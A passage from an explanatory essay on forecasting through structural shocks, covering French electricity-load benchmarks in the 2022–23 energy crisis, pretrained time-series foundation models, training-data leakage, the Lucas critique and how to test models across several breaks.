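Doumèche and colleagues compared several load models on this period, training them on data from January 2013 to 1 September 2022 and testing them from then to the end of February 2023. The table gives some of the results. The middle column leaves out holidays and adjacent days, which are hard to forecast in any year.

| Model | MAPE, all days | MAPE, without holidays | RMSE, all days |
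|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's load repeated | 5.5% | 5.0% | 4.0 GW |
| GAM | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.3 GW |
| Random forest | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5 GW |
| SARIMA | 3.1% | 2.6% | 2.4 GW |
| Kalman filter, $Q$ = 0 | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.1 GW |
| Kalman filter, $Q$ above 0 | 1.9% | 1.6% | 1.4 GW |
| VIKING | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.5 GW |
| Weighted combination | 1.8% | 1.4% | 1.4 GW |
| Online WeaKL | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.1 GW |

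The GAM has the same form as the one in the earlier French study, which had an error of 1.39% from September 2019 to mid-March 2020. This GAM's error was about two and a half times as large in roughly the same season three years later. It would have been larger still without the previous day's load as a predictor, which let the forecasts partly follow the fall in demand.

The lockdown data helped the GAM little because there were few of them and the model had no term for them. The eight weeks of the first lockdown were 1.6% of the training days. If load was 6 GW lower in those weeks, including them lowered the model's estimated average load by about 0.1 GW. Daily updating did not help much either when the filter gave old days as much weight as new ones. The Kalman filter with $Q = 0$ had processed every day of the pandemic and continued to update through the crisis, but its error was still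 3.1%.

A dedicated lockdown term would not have solved the problem. Suppose that in the simplified country the energy crisis makes people heat less, so that load becomes $40 + 0.8h$, compared with $34 + 1.2h$ during lockdown. At 15 degrees of cold, both shocks lower load from 55 to 52 GW. At 5 degrees, load is 40 GW under lockdown and 44 GW in the energy crisis, while at 25 degrees it is 64 GW and 60 GW. A forecaster who reused the lockdown formula in the energy crisis would therefore be 4 GW too low on the mild days and 4 GW too high on the cold ones.

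### What carried over was the speed of adjustment

The online WeaKL, the most accurate method in the table, later beat the winning score of the IEEE competition. A penalty on changes in each of its multipliers keeps the multiplier nearly constant when set high and lets it change within days when set low.

Doumèche and colleagues chose the penalties that gave the lowest error from 1 April to 1 June 2020. Forecasters normally tune a model on the period just before the test, but the months before September 2022 contained no comparable break. The multipliers came only from data after 1 July 2020. The model could therefore change at a rate tuned on the lockdown, but how it changed depended on data from the crisis winter.

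A simple model shows why speed can carry over. Suppose a forecaster tracks the average load by moving the estimate a share $g$ of the way towards each day's outcome. Load drops by $\Delta$ once in $T$ days, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Over those $T$ days, the squared error in excess of the noise adds up to about

$$\frac{\Delta^2/g + T\sigma^2 g}{2-g}.$$

The first term is the error from following the drop too slowly, and the second is the error from following noise. With a drop of 6 GW and noise of 2 GW, the best share is 0.09 if one drop occurs in 1,000 days, but 0.32 if the forecaster tunes on a 60-day window that contains the drop. Tuning on the drop therefore lowers the RMSE from 2.8 to 2.4 GW in the two months around a shock, but raises it by about 5%, from 2.1 to 2.2 GW, over the full 1,000 days. The formula doesn't depend on why load changed or whether it rose or fell.

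The formula's result depends on the size of the drop. If the next drop is 2 GW, the best share for a 60-day window is 0.12, so a forecaster who had tuned on the lockdown would adjust too fast. France's two shocks were both large relative to the noise, which may be why the lockdown was a useful guide.

The benchmark supports this reading but doesn't prove it. Moving from the GAM to VIKING cut the error by 1.7 points, and moving on to the online WeaKL cut it by another 0.3, so most of the gain came from adapting at all. The last 0.3 points may come from tuning on the lockdown, or from the WeaKL calculating the multipliers exactly while the filters approximate them. Testing a WeaKL tuned on a calm period would separate these two explanations. The tuning window also began two weeks after the lockdown did, so it covered the reopening but missed the fall in March.

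### Models pretrained on many series

A pretrained time-series model, or time-series foundation model, offers another kind of preparation. It is a large neural network trained once on a huge collection of series from many fields. Examples are Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM, Salesforce's Moirai (trained on 27 billion observations) and Nixtla's TimeGPT (trained on over 100 billion). A forecaster feeds in the recent history of a new series and gets a forecast without estimating any parameters, which is called zero-shot forecasting. Since the collection contains many jumps and recoveries, the network could learn what series usually do after a jump, much as the penalties in France captured how fast to adjust.

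*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tests this on New Zealand's GDP and three broad sectors. It forecasts year-on-year growth one quarter ahead, from 1999 to 2024, and splits the results into periods. The table gives the mean absolute error for the goods-producing industries, in percentage points of growth.

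| Model | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023 to third quarter of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest growth rate repeated | 1.19 | 11.13 | 1.71 |
| ARIMA | 1.13 | 8.73 | 4.71 |
| TimeGPT | 1.02 | 9.50 | 3.85 |
| Chronos (small) | 1.22 | 8.30 | 2.13 |
| Moirai (base) | 0.30 | 2.73 | 0.57 |

Moirai was by far the most accurate model in every period, but its error was nine times as large in 2020–2022 as before, about the same multiple as for the rule that repeats the latest growth rate. The other models' errors were seven to nine times as large. After 2022 the repeating rule came closest to its old accuracy, and ARIMA, which the team re-estimated on a sample that included the pandemic, recovered most slowly. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues conclude that pretrained models recover faster than classical ones, which these results support for ARIMA but not for the repeating rule. They also warn that "zero-shot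 does not equal shock-proof", because forecasts can overreact for a few quarters after a shock.

Moirai's lead is suspiciously large. Even in the calm years its error was a quarter of the other models'. On American data, the same family of models did no better than a simple benchmark. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, forecast 120 monthly US series and divided each model's RMSE by that of an autoregression with one lag. One month ahead, from 1985 to 2019, the median ratio was 0.999 for the largest Moirai, 0.961 for Chronos and 0.965 for a standard factor model, which summarises many series in a few common movements. The New Zealand data may suit Moirai, but Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that its training data may have included the series they used to test it.

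### Hindsight in the training data

The documented training data of three of the six pretrained models in the American study (Lag-Llama, Moirai and IBM's TTM) include a public archive that contains much of the database the 120 series come from. All six models were released between February and May 2024. The pretrained models did relatively better from 2020 to 2022 than before, but Carriero and colleagues caution that the models' training data include the pandemic.

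The invented growth series from the discussion of outliers, which falls to −70 and then rebounds to +20, shows how this can distort a test. A forecast that applies the carry-over from before the crash would be −35 for the month of the rebound. A network whose training data included thousands of series from 2020 could have learned that collapses of this size reversed quickly. It would forecast a rebound, and its test score would reflect accuracy that no forecaster could have had at the time. That score could mislead a forecaster in the next shock, which may not reverse.

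To gauge how much hindsight could matter, Carriero and colleagues also gave it to the econometric models, estimating a VAR and the factor model on all the data up to December 2022 and then forecasting 1985 to 2019 again. Both models had originally been roughly as accurate as the pretrained ones, but with hindsight they were clearly better and beat the autoregression on most series at every horizon. The experiment probably exaggerates how much hindsight helps a pretrained model, since a VAR fits the noise in its sample, whereas a network spreads its parameters over a vast number of unrelated series. It still shows that equal scores in the original comparison did not mean the models forecast equally well.

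Leaving the target series out of the training data does not prevent leakage, because other series record the same events. A network trained on Australian output up to 2024 has information about New Zealand's output in 2020. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) therefore recommends test periods that start after all the training data end. But it also reports that the size of this indirect leakage is largely unknown, and that studies have found a significant effect of direct overlap between training and test data only in isolated cases.

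Training a model on data from after the forecast date can even make its forecasts worse. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, used five sets of pretrained models that their developers had retrained from scratch on data to the end of each successive year. This let them make the same stock-market forecast, from the same past returns, with models trained to different dates. For US returns, the models trained past the forecast date had larger mean squared errors in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon. Adding another year of training data from before the forecast date lowered the error by 0.7% of the benchmark's, while adding the first year after that date raised the error by 5.7%. With training data from many countries, the models trained past the forecast date had a small advantage.

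The later models had learned relations from later markets, and these fit earlier markets less well. Stock returns are barely predictable in any case, so this result is a poor guide to how hindsight affects GDP forecasts for 2020, where one memorable event dominates the errors. But it does mean that the direction of the bias is uncertain, so nobody can correct a contaminated score just by lowering it.

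One solution is to train without any future data. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, pretrained a small network of one million parameters on about ten million simulated series. They then adjusted it for each forecast date, using further series simulated from econometric models that they had fitted to the figures available at that date. Statistical offices later revise their first estimates of GDP growth by more than a percentage point on average (at an annual rate), so this method also avoids the advantage that a network trained on final figures has over forecasters working in real time. Each adjustment takes nine minutes, which made it practical to repeat for every date. The model beat the autoregression in about 80% of cases and matched or surpassed Chronos-2, a much larger network released in October 2025. A pretrained model can therefore be competitive on economic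 data in general without having seen future data, but these averages over all dates don't show whether it copes better with breaks.

### Tests on later data

Researchers can also wait for new data. *Impermanent* (2026) is a live benchmark in which models forecast activity on the software platform GitHub, such as the number of code changes, and must submit each forecast before the outcome exists. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) argues for the same approach across time series generally, since new observations arrive constantly. *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) uses an easier method, comparing accuracy on a well-known dataset from a 2014 competition with accuracy on prices from 2025, which are less likely to overlap with the training data.

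Hindsight can still affect a test that uses only data from after a model's release. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) forecasts the carbon intensity of electricity in nine Nordic zones and scores the models only on hours after their release. The paper notes that this is not a live test, because the researchers produced the forecasts when the outcomes were already known. They fixed their analysis plan in advance and added a separate log in which a scheduled job issues each forecast while most of the 96 hours it covers are still in the future. One of the models came out on 15 October 2026 and the paper is from November, so that model's post-release period lasted a few weeks at most.

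Such a short period is unlikely to contain a structural break. A clean test in ordinary weeks shows only that a model works in ordinary weeks, while a test over 2020 includes a break but may be contaminated. For now, the better evidence of how a pretrained model handles shocks comes from testing models with dated training data, such as the annual models that Chen and colleagues used, on a break after the cut-off. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) adds that a model can still be familiar with a problem from pretraining even when the test is free of contamination. Next month's load on a grid is new information, but it is hardly a new kind of problem for a model trained on that grid's earlier load.

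### Do learned relations survive a change of policy?

An old argument holds that forecasting models should not stay accurate after a structural shock. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas wrote, in a passage that Rossi quotes, that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". He reasoned that such models summarise people's decisions, which depend on the policy people expect. If the policy changes, people decide differently, and the old coefficients no longer describe their behaviour. Lucas was writing about economists who used a model's coefficients to predict the effect of a new policy, but the argument also applies to a load model during a lockdown.

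A relation learned from a lockdown can also change. New Zealand's strictest restrictions came with a much smaller fall in electricity demand in 2021 than in 2020, and by then firms and households had had a year to reorganise. A model trained on the first lockdown would have learned how people respond to restrictions that are new to them.

Policy can hide a relation as well as change it. Rossi notes that if policymakers try to remove all predictable movement in a variable, simple statistical models may fail to predict it because the policy works. In a room with a perfect thermostat, the weather outside does not predict the temperature inside, even though the room still loses heat to the cold. If the thermostat breaks, the weather immediately becomes a good predictor, but a model trained while the thermostat worked could not have learned this.

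The usual answer to the Lucas critique is to build models from relationships that policy doesn't change. For example, a lockdown doesn't change how much heat a house loses per degree of cold, because that depends on its walls. On this view, the formula that included workplace attendance, $40 + 1.0h - 0.12z + 0.004zh$, should hold before, during and after a lockdown. Evidence from France gives this some support. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* finds that data on where people were also improved forecasts in the winter of the energy crisis, when offices were open and demand fell for a different reason.

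But the fall itself came from savings, which attendance could not explain. Even a perfect formula for the lockdown would have described a stable relation but left out this cause. Nobody could have estimated the response to record prices before they occurred, just as nobody could have estimated the effect of empty offices before 2020. I think this is the strongest limit on the stable-causes view. A well-chosen relation may transfer, but a large shock often works through something that had barely varied before.

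One past shock is also little evidence about the range of possible shocks. If past and future shocks come from the same population in random order, the chance that the next is larger than all $n$ past ones is $1/(n+1)$. That is one half after one shock and one tenth after nine. Fifty countries that locked down in the same month do not count as fifty shocks here. The assumption that shocks come from one population is optimistic, since a pandemic and a gas shortage have little in common.

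### A case of stable predictability

Some models do appear to stay accurate through several shocks. In *Electricity Market Predictability*, Cai, Li and Wang (2025) forecast daily changes in Singapore's wholesale electricity price with 15 individual models, including regressions, tree-based models and neural networks, over a test period from 2018 to 2023. They report that predictability stayed relatively stable and did not decline, although earlier studies had found disappointing accuracy after major shocks.

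Cai and colleagues re-estimated their models every month on all the data so far, so the result is not evidence on whether relations from before 2020 still held. They did find that the relations changed. Their tests for breaks in how much each predictor mattered most often dated breaks to September 2021, when the energy crisis began.

Cai and colleagues measure accuracy with $R^2$, the share of the variation in price changes that a model explains compared with a simple benchmark. It was about 44% for the best individual models. Predictability was higher in volatile periods than in quiet ones, but errors can still grow. If price changes become twice as large and $R^2$ stays at 44%, the typical error doubles, which matters to a power company that has to pay for its errors.

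### How to test for a regime nobody has seen

Testing a model on several breaks is better than testing it on one, and most long series have more than one. In France, the 15-day average gap between actual and expected electricity load left its normal range in the lockdowns and again in the winter of 2022–23. A forecaster can go through such breaks in order, each time fitting the model's parameters on data from before the break, tuning its speed of adjustment on an earlier break, and scoring its forecasts on the weeks that follow. The energy-crisis benchmark is one round of this exercise. A useful second round would be to tune on the crisis and test on the lockdown. No one could have done that in real time, but it would show whether the two shocks call for the same speed of adjustment.

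The forecaster should report scores for each break separately, because the largest break would otherwise dominate the average. The forecaster should also report accuracy in ordinary months, because the faster setting gives up some accuracy in those months to protect against breaks, and the company may decide the loss is too large.

A model trained on data that include a break may still be tested on a period without one. *Automated Spatio-Temporal Weather Modeling for Load Forecasting* (2024) trains French load models on 2018 to 2022, which covers the pandemic and the start of the energy crisis, and tests them from January 2023 to May 2024. By January the energy savings had been under way for three months, so the models had already adjusted to the lower demand. The test is realistic for the period after a shock and the return to normal in spring, but it does not cover the first weeks, when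 the errors are largest.

As Chen and colleagues recommend, a forecaster using a pretrained model needs to know, for every forecast, the dates of the last observation used to make it and the last one used in training. If the developer does not disclose the training date, a break before the model's release is weak evidence of how the model handles shocks, because it may have been trained on data from after the break. The forecaster can still run the model live alongside the existing one and wait for new data to compare them.

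Average error alone may not reveal that a model has become biased. The load model's forecasts settle 1.8 GW too high because yesterday's load corrects only part of a drop. With noise of 2 GW, its MAE rises from 1.6 to 2.2 GW, which might pass for a bad two weeks. If its 80% intervals still have their old width, they now cover only 63% of outcomes, with 35% falling below the interval and 1% above it, when each should be 10%. An operator who schedules reserves from the interval would pay for plants it did not need on about one day in three.

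The main tests of models after 2020 rarely check the models' forecast ranges. The energy-crisis benchmark compares RMSE and MAPE, which measure only point-forecast error. Carriero and colleagues limit their study of US series to point forecasts and leave forecast ranges to later work. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues write that intervals stay too wide after a shock, but they give no coverage figures and list them as a next step. So there is decent evidence on how adaptive and pretrained models' central forecasts perform in a second shock, but very little on whether their stated uncertainty is reliable.
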